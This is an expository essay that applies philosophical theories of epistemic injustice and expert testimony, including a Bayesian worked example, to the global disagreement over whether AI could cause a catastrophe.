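# Epistemic injustice claims in the global dispute over AI catastrophe

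## What are the charges, and what is epistemic injustice?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, a person who can inform others, make sense of their own life and take part in inquiry. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its best-known form in *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing* (2007), and other writers have since applied it to law, healthcare, education and science. It also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers believe that AI may cause a catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Others find this far-fetched or think it distracts from existing harms. People on both sides, and people in countries that neither side says much about, complain that those with influence do not take their judgment seriously.

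### Assessments of AI catastrophe, and three complaints about them

An assessment of AI catastrophe is a judgment about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how, how soon and with what probability. Some assessments are numbers, such as a percentage chance of extinction by a given date. Others are arguments about a mechanism, or decisions that a particular system is safe enough to release. The laboratories that build the largest AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and publish some of the results. Researchers survey AI specialists or experienced forecasters for their probabilities. International panels of experts summarise the published research for governments, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI for this purpose.

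Nobody can check these judgments against a record of past AI catastrophes. A minister who reads that the danger is grave, or negligible, cannot redo the reasoning from scratch and in practice has to decide whom to believe. Much therefore depends on whom people consider credible, and three groups say they are given too little credibility.

Critics say experts in North America and Europe give too little weight to what people elsewhere think about AI risk. They say these experts take a judgment from Nairobi or Jakarta less seriously than the same judgment from San Francisco, or treat it only as information about local conditions.

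Skeptics think AI catastrophe is very unlikely, too speculative to estimate, or overrated as a priority. Risk-concerned experts are researchers who think it is likely enough to be a leading priority. Some skeptics say these experts don't answer their objections and attribute their doubts to ignorance, complacency or commercial interest.

People who warn of catastrophe make much the same complaint about their critics. They say these critics dismiss them without examining the argument, treating them as cranks, as people who have read too much science fiction, or as salesmen whose talk of danger advertises the power of their products.

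All of these complaints could be true at once, because they concern different audiences. A skeptic may be ignored in a laboratory where nearly everyone fears catastrophe, while government officials laugh at someone who warns of it. It is also possible that none of the complaints amounts to an injustice, since people ignore one another for many reasons, including lack of time and the belief, sometimes correct, that the speaker is wrong. Fricker's theory is an attempt to explain when ignoring someone is an injustice.

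### Testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) bases her account on every hearer's duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence supports has a credibility deficit, and one who gets more has a credibility excess. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer's prejudice causes a credibility deficit.

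Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since boyhood. Robinson used to help with odd jobs at the Ewells' house. When the prosecutor asks why he worked there for nothing, he answers truthfully that he felt sorry for Mayella. The answer destroys whatever trust the white jurors had begun to feel, because the town's racial code does not allow a Black man to pity a white woman. They convict him. Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has shaped how they perceive him as a speaker.

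This kind of prejudice does not require malice, or even awareness. In the film script of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, silences her by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means it kindly, but Fricker treats the remark as an exercise of identity power, her term for control over others that works through shared ideas about social identity, in this case about what it is to be a man or a woman.

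*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes a real case that is closer to the AI dispute, because the speakers were warning of a danger. In 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to draw the city's water from a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. An outsider could confirm the lead in Flint, like the disabled arm in the courtroom, without relying on the speaker's word. There is no such definite fact to check for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so anyone who wants to show that hearers believed a skeptic, or a person who warns, less than the evidence warranted must first argue about what the evidence warrants.

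Identity prejudice is prejudice for or against people because of some feature of their social identity, such as race, class or nationality. Fricker accepts some generalisations about groups, because hearers have to judge speakers quickly and cannot do so without stereotypes, some of which are reliable, like the common view that the family doctor knows about illness. A negative stereotype becomes an identity prejudice when the person who holds it resists contrary evidence because of some ethically bad feeling about the group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells a case that Fricker took from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone believes that women are poor abstract thinkers, and he meets no evidence against it. His belief is false, but he is not irrational to hold it. If he still holds it after studying beside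 very capable women at university, he is prejudiced. Similarly, an engineer in California might assume that nobody in Brazil does serious work on AI risk because he has never come across any. Whether he is prejudiced depends on how he reacts when someone shows him the work. The philosopher Endre Begby reads the Solomon case differently, and argues that a person's circumstances can lead them into prejudiced beliefs for which they deserve no moral blame.

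Some credibility deficits have nothing to do with prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man on the web, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor, when he is in fact a fellow ethicist working in a medical department. When he offers a firm opinion on a debate in moral philosophy, the ethicist gives it less weight than she would give a colleague's. This is an innocent error, and in Fricker's view it does him no testimonial injustice. She says the same of a variant in which the web search was hopelessly careless. That mistake is blameworthy as inquiry, but it does not insult him as a knower. Fricker concedes that the point is largely terminological, and that others may prefer to speak of a weak form of injustice here.

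The choice of terminology affects whether a flawed AI survey counts as an injustice. Suppose that a team polls AI researchers about extinction and misses nearly every African university because it took its mailing list from a few large conferences. On Fricker's account, this may be careless and the result may mislead, but it is not a testimonial injustice unless prejudice explains the gap. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that structural injustices can also grow out of habits that are innocent in themselves. These include ethnocentrism, a bias in favour of one's own groups, and what she terms the shared reality bias, the tendency of people who interact often to converge in their view of the world. Both are useful among people who inquire together, but they do harm when advantaged and disadvantaged groups live and work apart,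 because the advantaged then hear mainly one another. Laboratories whose staff read the same papers and socialise together could easily develop a shared reality bias, even if nobody there was prejudiced against foreigners. A critic who follows Anderson can therefore call the mailing list part of an injustice without accusing the survey team of prejudice.

Fricker also separates systematic from incidental testimonial injustice. A systematic case comes from a prejudice that "tracks" a person through many areas of life, depriving them of jobs, schooling and legal protection as well as credibility. Racial prejudice tracks Tom Robinson in this way. An incidental case comes from a prejudice with only local effect. In one of her examples, the referees of a science journal dogmatically dislike a research method and discount every paper that uses it. In another, the scientists at a large conference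 regard philosophers of science as out of touch and dismiss whatever they say.

These academic examples closely resemble the quarrel between skeptics and risk-concerned experts, though Fricker was not writing about AI and applying her distinction to it is an interpretation. "Doomer", as a label for people who fear catastrophe, works rather like "philosopher of science" at that conference, and contempt for arguments about machines that do not exist yet is rather like the referees' contempt for a method. Neither prejudice, if it is one, affects how a person is treated at a bank or a police station, but a prejudice about race or nationality may well do so. On Fricker's terms, the charge about non-Western judgments therefore alleges an injustice that could be systematic. The skeptics and those who warn are describing, at most, incidental injustices, except where hearers also hold a speaker's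 sex, race or class against them. An incidental injustice can still be serious, since Fricker allows that a local prejudice can ruin someone's life if it repeatedly harms the project they care about most.

### Hermeneutical injustice

Sometimes the problem arises before anyone can decide whether to believe a speaker, because she cannot make herself understood. The standard case is that of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there subjected her to sexual advances until she left her job and applied for unemployment insurance. BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra publication, quotes the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller as saying that Wood was at a loss for an answer when the claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years. She did not get the insurance. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) recounts that Wood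 found the experience upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but knew that none of these words captured it. She then met with other women who compared their experiences and came up with the term "sexual harassment". Feminists were using it readily within a few years, and it later entered general use.

Fricker calls what Wood suffered hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation). A person suffers it when she cannot make sense of an important part of her social experience, or cannot explain it to others, because her group has not had a fair chance to shape shared concepts. That unequal chance is hermeneutical marginalization. The injustice has no individual culprit. Wood's harasser lacked the concept too, but the lack did him no harm and may have suited him. Fricker, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this to a health service that is free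 for everything except dental care. Everyone has the same gap in coverage, but it harms only those who cannot afford a dentist.

Wood is an extreme case, since at first she could not explain the matter even to herself. Fricker places Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, at the other extreme. Joe is an educated, white, middle-class man who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. He understands what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police have no box for it on their form. Many cases lie between these. In one of Fricker's examples, the children of Caribbean immigrants to post-war Britain saw themselves as British citizens, owed what Britain owed its other citizens, while white Britons asked whether to "accept" or "reject" them. The immigrants' children understood their position and had a concept for it that worked well among themselves, but it failed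 when they used it with the people who had power.

This middle kind of case matters most for the AI dispute, because a community may have a settled way of describing what AI does to it that the people who write risk reports do not share. Testimonial injustice can widen this gap. Fricker points out that if hearers keep discounting what a group says, its ideas do not enter the common stock of concepts, and the group's next speaker is harder to understand.

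The idea has limits. Fricker contrasts it with what the philosopher Charles Mills named white ignorance, white people's self-serving failure to take in facts about race. For example, after the Second World War, British film-makers made many films about it that show no Black Caribbean or African soldiers. People had the concepts to understand that such soldiers had fought, but that fact was overlooked. Similarly, if a committee in London leaves out what researchers in India have written about AI risk in plain technical English, the omission may be unfair, but a missing concept does not explain it. It is also hard to see how a forecast alone could be the subject of a hermeneutical injustice, because the injustice concerns a person's own social experience, and nobody has experienced the end of humanity. People's experience of technology already in use could be the subject of one, and they may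 offer that experience as evidence about what is coming.

### Later additions to the theory

Later philosophers have described wrongs that Fricker's two categories omit or only partly cover. Several of these fit complaints in the AI dispute better than the trial of Tom Robinson does.

Three of these ideas come from the American philosopher Kristie Dotson. *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, first published in 2011, examines how hearers silence members of oppressed groups through "pernicious ignorance", which is roughly harmful ignorance that they show reliably. In testimonial quieting, the audience does not recognise the speaker as a knower. For instance, a woman reports sexist behaviour at work, and her colleagues hold a meeting about it without inviting her because they think she is too involved to be useful. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic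 Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, define testimonial smothering as limiting one's own testimony because of a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply it. They also regard it as a form of paternalism, since the speaker interferes with the audience's inquiry, for the audience's own good, without consulting it.

Smothering is easy to imagine among people who study AI. A young researcher who fears catastrophe might leave the word "extinction" out of a grant application, and a skeptic at a laboratory might keep quiet at lunch. Both would be smothering their testimony if they reasonably feared that speaking was risky and the risk arose from their hearers' ignorance. Smothered testimony is hard to document because it leaves no trace in papers or surveys. Not every silence is smothering, either. Fricker notes that a group may deliberately keep its understanding of the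 world to itself, and quotes the novelist Alice Walker, whose parents, in the segregated American South, discussed white people "as if they were the weather".

Dotson's third idea is contributory injustice, in which a marginalized group has developed terms that fit its experience but hearers refuse to use them. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, follows the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus in describing these hearers as relying on ill-suited concepts when better ones are available. For example, an employer in the late 1970s might have had sexual harassment explained to him and still filed the complaint as a clash of personalities. Pohlhaus calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance, in which powerful people continue not to know something even though the evidence and the concepts are within their reach. An AI panel would show it if its members understood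 how a community describes a certain harm but still sorted every submission into "misuse" or "accident" because those were the headings they had.

Fricker and her successors disagree about who is to blame for hermeneutical injustice. José Medina, another philosopher who has extended her work, argues that hearers who are not properly open to others can be perpetrators of it. Fricker agrees that such hearers may be at fault but denies that this makes them perpetrators of the whole injustice. In her view, they are responsible for their own part in it, but the injustice itself is structural. A critic of Western experts must therefore choose between blaming particular people and blaming the structure they work within.

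A person can also be believed and still be shut out. In Christopher Hookway's example, a student asks a question to contribute to a class discussion, and the others ignore it out of prejudice. She has asserted nothing, so no one has disbelieved her. Fricker now accepts this as a limiting case of testimonial injustice. Mollema classes it separately, as participatory injustice, and cites scientific inquiry as a place where it occurs. For example, a workshop on AI risk might invite a Kenyan researcher and accept everything she reports about how people in Kenya use AI, but move on without comment when she asks whether the workshop's main scenario makes sense. If the reason is prejudice, her hosts are treating her as a source of data rather than as a fellow inquirer.

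Giving a speaker too much credibility can do similar damage, though philosophers differ on whether it is an injustice. Fricker at first thought it was, then changed her mind. In her view, patients who take an overworked family doctor for a specialist place an unwelcome burden on him but hardly insult him as a knower. She makes an exception for a man whom admirers have flattered since childhood until he can no longer take criticism, but only for the flattery as a whole, not for each instance. Medina holds that excess credibility should count as an epistemic injustice when it comes from prejudice. Emmalon Davis, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how such excess can wrong the person who receives it. Hearers who assume that all Asians are good at mathematics overrate an Asian speaker on that subject, fail to see her as an individual, and welcome her contributions only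 where the stereotype says she is strong. Mollema reports a related point from Pohlhaus, that others expect scholars from the global South to be rich sources of knowledge about their cultures of origin. This expectation hides the work that such knowledge takes and treats one scholar as representative of a whole culture, even though it looks like respect.

Giving one party too much credibility may also mean giving another too little. Fricker rejects this as a general picture, arguing that credibility is not scarce and that a hearer can give every speaker exactly as much as the evidence supports. Yet she describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and Mayella Ewell's, and in such a contest any extra belief the jury gives Ewell is taken from Robinson. David Coady (2017) treats credibility as a good that, like education or expertise, people can distribute fairly or unfairly.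 This view suits complaints about seats on a panel, places in a survey and the hours a minister spends listening to experts, which are finite even if credibility is not. If ten laboratory scientists and one sociologist address a committee, the allocation can be unfair even if nobody doubted the sociologist's word.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite Coady's work in support of their attempt to quantify these wrongs. They define a deficit as Δ = |I\* − I|, where I\* is the condition a person ought to enjoy and I is the condition she does enjoy. For testimonial injustice, I\* is the speaker's reliability, r, and I is the credibility the hearer assigns to her, c, so the deficit is |r − c| when c is smaller than r. If a speaker's reliability is 0.8 and a hearer assigns her a credibility of 0.5, the deficit is 0.3.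 Quaresmini and colleagues add that a deficit amounts to injustice only when it is systematic and shaped by identity prejudice. To apply the formula, each complainant would need values for both credibility and reliability. A researcher could estimate credibility from citations or from an experiment in which readers see the same argument under different names. Reliability about AI catastrophe is far harder to estimate, because no such event has yet tested anyone's judgment.

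### Who uses this vocabulary

Few parties to the dispute over AI catastrophe use Fricker's terms. Critics of Western dominance, skeptics and those who warn of disaster mostly say in ordinary words that others ignore, mock or exclude them. The writers who do apply the terms to AI are mainly philosophers and ethicists of technology, and they usually write about wrongs that AI systems help to inflict. Kay and colleagues write about generative models that repeat prejudices from their training data or serve speakers of some languages badly. Quaresmini and colleagues write about platforms whose rankings determine who gets seen. Mollema comes closest to the dispute by listing the exclusion of the global South from AI governance among the sources of epistemic injustice. His complaint is about who takes part in making rules, which is not quite the same as how much weight experts give to a judgment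 about catastrophe.

Kay and colleagues relay the criticism that Fricker did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. They point to Patricia Hill Collins, who built a theory of knowledge on the experience of Black women, and to Gayatri Spivak, who argued in 1988 that elites presume to speak for the people they disenfranchise. Kay and colleagues still adopt Fricker's framework because they find it expressive and because later work on algorithms has drawn on it. The criticism has some bearing on the AI dispute, where a commentator in Oxford or Boston may be tempted to explain to people in Lagos what wrong they have suffered. A person who says "they never listen to us" has alleged neglect. Calling that testimonial injustice adds two claims she may not have made: that her hearers gave her less credibility than the evidence warranted, and that they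 did so because of a prejudice about who she is.

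## How can an unjust discount be told from a justified one?

How much credibility a speaker deserves depends first of all on what she is talking about.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a lawyer from a legal aid office in Nairobi tells a meeting on AI risk that an automated lending system has cut off several of her clients without explanation. She adds that she thinks an AI catastrophe this century is very unlikely, and that governments should deal with systems like the lender's before they worry about extinction. She has described a harm she has seen, given a rough probability for a future event and ranked two priorities. A person can be a good authority on one of these and a poor one on the others.

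The lawyer is credible about the harm because she was in a position to see it and describes it accurately. In *Experts* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that a juror who knows nothing about a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. People at the meeting can likewise ask when the clients applied, whether the lender was using the system by then and whether the lawyer has seen the refusal letters. She probably knows more about the harm than anyone else in the room, though she may not know why the system turned her clients down.

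Goldman thinks a lay person's best evidence for judging a prediction may be the speaker's track record. His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. People who see someone get many such predictions right can infer that she has knowledge they lack, without learning any astronomy.

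Predictions of AI catastrophe fit this scheme badly. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to check the prediction, and a prediction that it will never happen can never be confirmed. People can check a forecaster's record on nearer questions, such as what AI models will be able to do next year. That record is some evidence, but a person might foresee technical progress very well and have no special insight into whether governments would keep control of the result. Goldman calls someone an expert in the weak sense if she knows the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it, and in the strong sense if she also has many true beliefs about the main questions and can use them to answer new ones. A lay person can find out who is an expert on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but two such experts can hold opposite views, and nobody can yet show which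 of them is an expert in the strong sense.

A ranking of priorities depends on probabilities, on what can be done about each problem, and on what matters. Two ministers might agree that the chance of catastrophe this century is 5% and still rank it differently, because one gives great weight to future generations and the other answers to voters without clean water. Skill at forecasting gives no special authority to settle that disagreement, but people do have some authority about their own needs and what they would give up. The philosopher Morten Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?*, remarks that airline passengers' deep interest in a safe flight should not give them a say in how to fly the plane. Passengers might still reasonably expect a say in the destination.

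*Guilty as charged?* (Dunne 2024) holds that testimonial injustice can also involve opinions, suggestions, critiques and questions. On that reading, ignoring a ranking could be a testimonial injustice even though a ranking is not testimony in the ordinary sense. Hearers could then wrong the lawyer over any of her three claims, but they would have to judge each one by its own standard.

Hearers often carry their trust or doubt about one kind of claim over to another. A parliamentary committee may ask a laboratory scientist who deserves belief about what a model can do how the country should spend its money. Someone at the Nairobi lawyer's meeting who thinks her forecast naive may start to doubt the refusal letters. One kind of claim can be evidence for another. If lenders and regulators failed to notice a faulty system for two years, that is some reason to doubt that institutions would notice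 a more dangerous one. But a person can supply evidence for a forecast without being an authority on it. Common slogans on both sides leave out a premise. "AI is already hurting people, so talk of extinction is a distraction" relies on an unstated forecast to get from a report to a ranking. "AI could kill everyone, so it must come first" starts from a forecast and reaches a ranking only by assuming a judgment about what else matters.

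### A worked example

Suppose a hearer thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then a speaker affirms it. How much he should change his estimate depends on how often she affirms claims of this kind when they are true and how often she affirms them when they are false. Say she affirms 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false, and she affirms 16 of each. Half of the claims she affirms are therefore true, so the hearer should raise his estimate to 50%.

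Now suppose prejudice leads him to treat the same speaker as if her rates were 60% and 40%. He expects her to affirm 12 of the 20 true claims and 32 of the 80 false ones, so when she affirms a claim, he puts its probability at 12 out of 44, or about 27%. He can honestly say that he listened to her and changed his mind, because his estimate did move in the right direction. The injustice is that he stopped 23 points short of where her actual rates would have taken him.

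The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (rate when true ÷ rate when false)

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The speaker's true rates give a ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4, and multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even. The prejudiced hearer multiplies by only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. When several speakers reach their views independently, the hearer multiplies the odds by each speaker's ratio.

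| Who affirms the claim | Multiply the odds by | Hearer's estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, fairly judged | 4 | 50% |
| The same speaker, judged with prejudice | 1.5 | about 27% |
| Three independent speakers, fairly judged | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | about 94% |
| Three independent speakers, judged with prejudice | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 | about 46% |
| Three speakers who repeat one source, fairly judged | 4 | 50% |

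A hearer can justly discount testimony because the speakers are not independent, but not because of who they are. If three speakers repeat one source, a hearer who reaches 50% after the first and stays there has done nobody an injustice, although he gives the second and third no weight. If the three are independent and he is prejudiced against all of them, he ends up less convinced than he should have been after hearing only one.

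The second half of that lesson needs a qualification, because who is speaking matters when it shows whether the speaker is in a position to know. In one of Goldman's examples, a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and it makes a great difference whether he is a professor of mathematics or a nine-year-old child. In another, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear a man describe the passing traffic, then open your eyes and find that he is blindfolded. Mathematical training and being able to see the traffic change the speaker's two rates, but nationality, race and class do not in themselves. When they correlate with something that does, such as having lived under a particular policy, the hearer can usually ask about that directly.

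Identity can also distort a hearer's estimate of how much speakers rely on one another. He might assume that three researchers in India are repeating one another but count three colleagues at a Californian laboratory as separate voices. He would then reach 50% in the first case and 94% in the second, with correct arithmetic both times. To justify the difference, he would need to know how each group came to its view.

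A low final estimate also doesn't show that a discount took place. A hearer who starts at 1% and judges the speaker fairly ends at about 4%. She may feel that he brushed her aside, but he gave her word the weight it deserved, and they disagree about his starting point. A starting point can also come from prejudice, for example if he thinks it absurd that anything important to AI safety could happen in Africa. The same arithmetic applies when a speaker denies a claim. If the speaker with rates of 80% and 20% denies it, a fair hearer drops from 20% to about 6%, while one who treats her rates as 60% and 40% drops only to about 14%. Skeptics can therefore suffer the same kind of discount as people who warn of catastrophe.

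Nobody knows the two rates for any real speaker on AI catastrophe. The example shows which facts would justify a discount if anyone could establish them.

### What Goldman offers a lay person

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree about a subject she cannot assess herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each side, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

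He is most wary of numbers, and gives a proof for the case of repeated sources. Let X and Y both believe a claim. Y's agreement adds to the evidence only if

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) > P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A guru's blind follower fails this test because both probabilities are 1. So does a looser follower who agrees with the guru 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Y doesn't have to be completely independent of X, though. She may read X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and then agree. If she would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, her agreement has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the hearer's probability in the example from 50% to 60%. Goldman rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices may presume independence until they learn otherwise, because the same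 third parties so often influence people who work in one field.

The philosopher David Coady disputes the principle behind the proof. In *When experts disagree*, he accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but says that non-independent opinions sometimes add something and that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may have exceptions. In the worked example, the hearer already knows how reliable the common source is, so the people who repeat it tell him nothing new. If he did not know, he could treat several careful people's decision to rely on that source as some evidence in its favour. A count of signatures on an open letter about AI may therefore be worth slightly more than Goldman allows, but much less than the same number of separate investigations.

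A novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, which limits how much the argument can help her. Goldman suggests that she can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a polished debater can give the same impression without the knowledge. This test can also mislead when one party has no chance to reply. A minister who reads only one side's reports will find no rebuttals from the other side and may conclude that there are none, so an earlier exclusion can make a later discount look reasonable.

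Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those authorities consider fundamental. That is reassuring in an old science with a long record of success. But if a few senior people in a young field both train the newcomers and judge their work, a novice who counts the newcomers' opinions and then their credentials may be counting the seniors' opinions twice.

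Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of published reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks it legitimate to trust an expert less when she has an interest and her rival has none, even if she is sincere. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder for a novice to see. It may come from the field's need to impress funders, or from a lack of people with other viewpoints, which can lead researchers to miss or undervalue relevant evidence. Critics of Western dominance can use the second explanation without accusing anyone of bad faith.

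Goldman describes his conclusions as "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and recommends giving up the problem because attempts to solve it will not reliably leave novices with better justified judgments. This pessimism is partly warranted for AI catastrophe, where track records are missing and conflicts of interest are everywhere. But governments still have to make decisions, and a novice who doesn't weigh the experts against each other will probably follow whichever one she happens to meet.

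### Byskov's conditions

Goldman's criteria concern how much to believe someone, but they don't cover when believing her too little is an injustice to her. Byskov addresses that question by identifying five conditions, each of which captures part of what can make an epistemic disadvantage unjust.

- **Disadvantage:** the speaker ends up worse off, either as a participant in discussion or socially and economically.
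- **Prejudice:** hearers judge her by unfair assumptions about who she is.
- **Stake:** the decision from which others exclude her affects her.
- **Knowledge:** she knows something relevant to that decision.
- **Social justice:** she already suffers from other injustices, such as poverty or racism.

The stake condition is the most distinctive. Byskov imagines ignoring his neighbour's advice on how to fill in his tax return. Even if the neighbour is an accountant and ignoring his excellent advice is foolish, he suffers no injustice, because the return is none of his business. But if Byskov owes the neighbour a large sum and won't be able to repay it if he gets the return wrong, the neighbour has a legitimate claim to a say. Byskov wants to keep the concept from applying too widely. Without such a limit, he says, every cyber security expert would suffer an epistemic injustice whenever a stranger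 chose a weak password.

Strictly requiring the speaker to have a stake in the decision excludes too much. Suppose a city's engineers ignore a sound warning about a bridge because it came from a woman, and she lives in another country and will never cross the bridge. She has no stake in it, but the engineers have still insulted her as a knower in the way Fricker describes. Byskov's final position covers her case because it requires any two of the five conditions, and she meets those of prejudice and relevant knowledge. He adds that meeting more conditions makes the injustice greater, and that some conditions count for more than others.

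The two-condition rule has the opposite fault of counting too many cases as unjust. A knowledgeable person with a stake in the outcome might miss a meeting because the organisers mistyped her address. She meets two conditions, yet Byskov agrees with Fricker that innocent errors are not injustices. It seems better to decide whether a discount is unjust by looking at how the hearers came to make it, and to treat a stake and existing disadvantage as making the wrong more serious.

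The stake condition is harder to apply to AI catastrophe than to the tax return. Human extinction would affect everybody, but that may not give everybody a claim, because Byskov specifies in a note that a person has a stake in a decision only if it is overwhelmingly likely to affect her. Byskov concedes that philosophers need to do more work on such uncertainty. Suppose a risk-concerned expert thinks a laboratory's decision to release a powerful model has a 10% chance of harming a farmer in Peru, while a skeptic thinks the chance is negligible. On Byskov's test, the farmer has no stake in the decision whichever of them is right. On a looser test, whether she has one depends on who is right about the risk. Her stake in a decision to use AI to assess her crop insurance is much easier to establish.

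The social justice condition also separates the three groups of complainants. Byskov argues that an Ivy League graduate whom someone once fails to believe suffers no epistemic injustice, because his background gives him more than his share of credibility everywhere else. On this view, a well-paid professor whose doubts or warnings about catastrophe meet with contempt at a conference has a weaker complaint than a researcher who has trouble getting a visa to attend. The professor's complaint fits more easily under Fricker's category of incidental injustice.

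### Explaining a view by its holder's motives or ignorance

People in this dispute often respond to a view by explaining why someone would hold it, for instance because she wants funding, is afraid of losing her job or has not understood the argument. Such explanations are sometimes correct. But to justify a discount, a motive has to make the speaker say the same thing whatever the facts are. In the worked example, if the salesman would call his product powerful 80% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1 and a hearer should stay at 20%.

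Someone who alleges a motive needs evidence that it has distorted what this speaker says, and should ask whether people on the other side have a comparable motive. An executive at an AI company may gain from warnings, which make the product sound impressive, and may also gain from reassurance, which keeps regulators away. If critics would call either statement self-interested, they cannot use the company's interest to decide which one to disbelieve. A motive also affects only how much weight to give a person's word. If she offers an argument that others can check, its quality does not depend on who offers it.

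The charge of ignorance is easier to test, because one can ask the person to set out the argument she rejects. If she does so accurately and still rejects it, ignorance doesn't explain her disagreement. Some people who make the charge treat her continued disagreement as proof that she hasn't really understood. They are then resisting contrary evidence as a prejudiced hearer does, though they may lack the bad feeling about a group that Fricker also requires for prejudice.

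Critics have often accused parents who hesitate to give their children the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella of gullibility and dogmatism, and many people have thought the accusation obviously fair. In *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam draws on ethnographic and sociological research to argue that in a significant range of cases the accusation is itself an epistemic injustice, and that it gets in the way of understanding why the parents hesitate. One can think the parents are wrong about the vaccine's safety and still find that their critics have misdescribed how they think. *Dealing with conspiracy theory attributions* examines a related practice in the same debate, discrediting critics of vaccination by claiming that they believe in a conspiracy theory. Its three cases include a claim of this kind about a doctoral thesis.

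### Conspiracy theorists and climate skeptics

Philosophers have debated whether conspiracy theorists can suffer testimonial injustice even when most experts regard them as plainly wrong. In *Conspiracy theory as heresy*, Coady (2021) argues that they can. In his view, the term "conspiracy theory" works as "heresy" did in medieval Europe. It has no settled definition, but it stigmatises people whose beliefs conflict with official ones. People do conspire, especially in politics, so a theory is not irrational merely because it involves a conspiracy. Coady considers the label a cause of testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense because it leads hearers to give a speaker less credence than they should.

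Coady's most persuasive example is Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell. When she accused her husband and other officials of conspiring, the White House tried to portray her claims as a product of mental illness. A court later convicted her husband of conspiracy and other crimes. Coady also criticises psychologists who treat the belief that American agencies carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a sign that someone is too ready to believe in conspiracies. He thinks the belief is false and irrational. But the hijackers and al-Qaeda did conspire to carry out the attacks, so the believers are wrong about who the conspirators were.

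His opponents reply that hearers are often right to be suspicious of conspiracy theories as a category. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* defines this position, generalism, as the view that conspiracy theories are defective by their very nature. Particularists reject it. In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham defends particularism against the philosopher Patrick Stokes and says that relying on a general presumption means deciding what to think before we have thought about it. Noordhof (2025) defends a position in between in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*. He identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularism conflicts even with this moderate claim. If he is right, a hearer who discounts a theory for one of those features is responding to the theory and need not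 be prejudiced against the person who believes it.

*The Normative Turn in Conspiracy Theory Theory?* welcomes the new attention to justice but traces much of the argument to a mostly unstated disagreement about how common conspiracies are. In the worked example, this is a disagreement about the hearer's starting probability. A hearer who starts at 1% is unreasonable if powerful people conspire often, but if they seldom do, he can give the speaker all the credibility she deserves and still not believe her. Arguments about AI catastrophe have the same structure. Someone who starts out thinking extinction absurd will change his view very little even if he gives the warning a fair hearing, and the person who warned him may mistake this for contempt.

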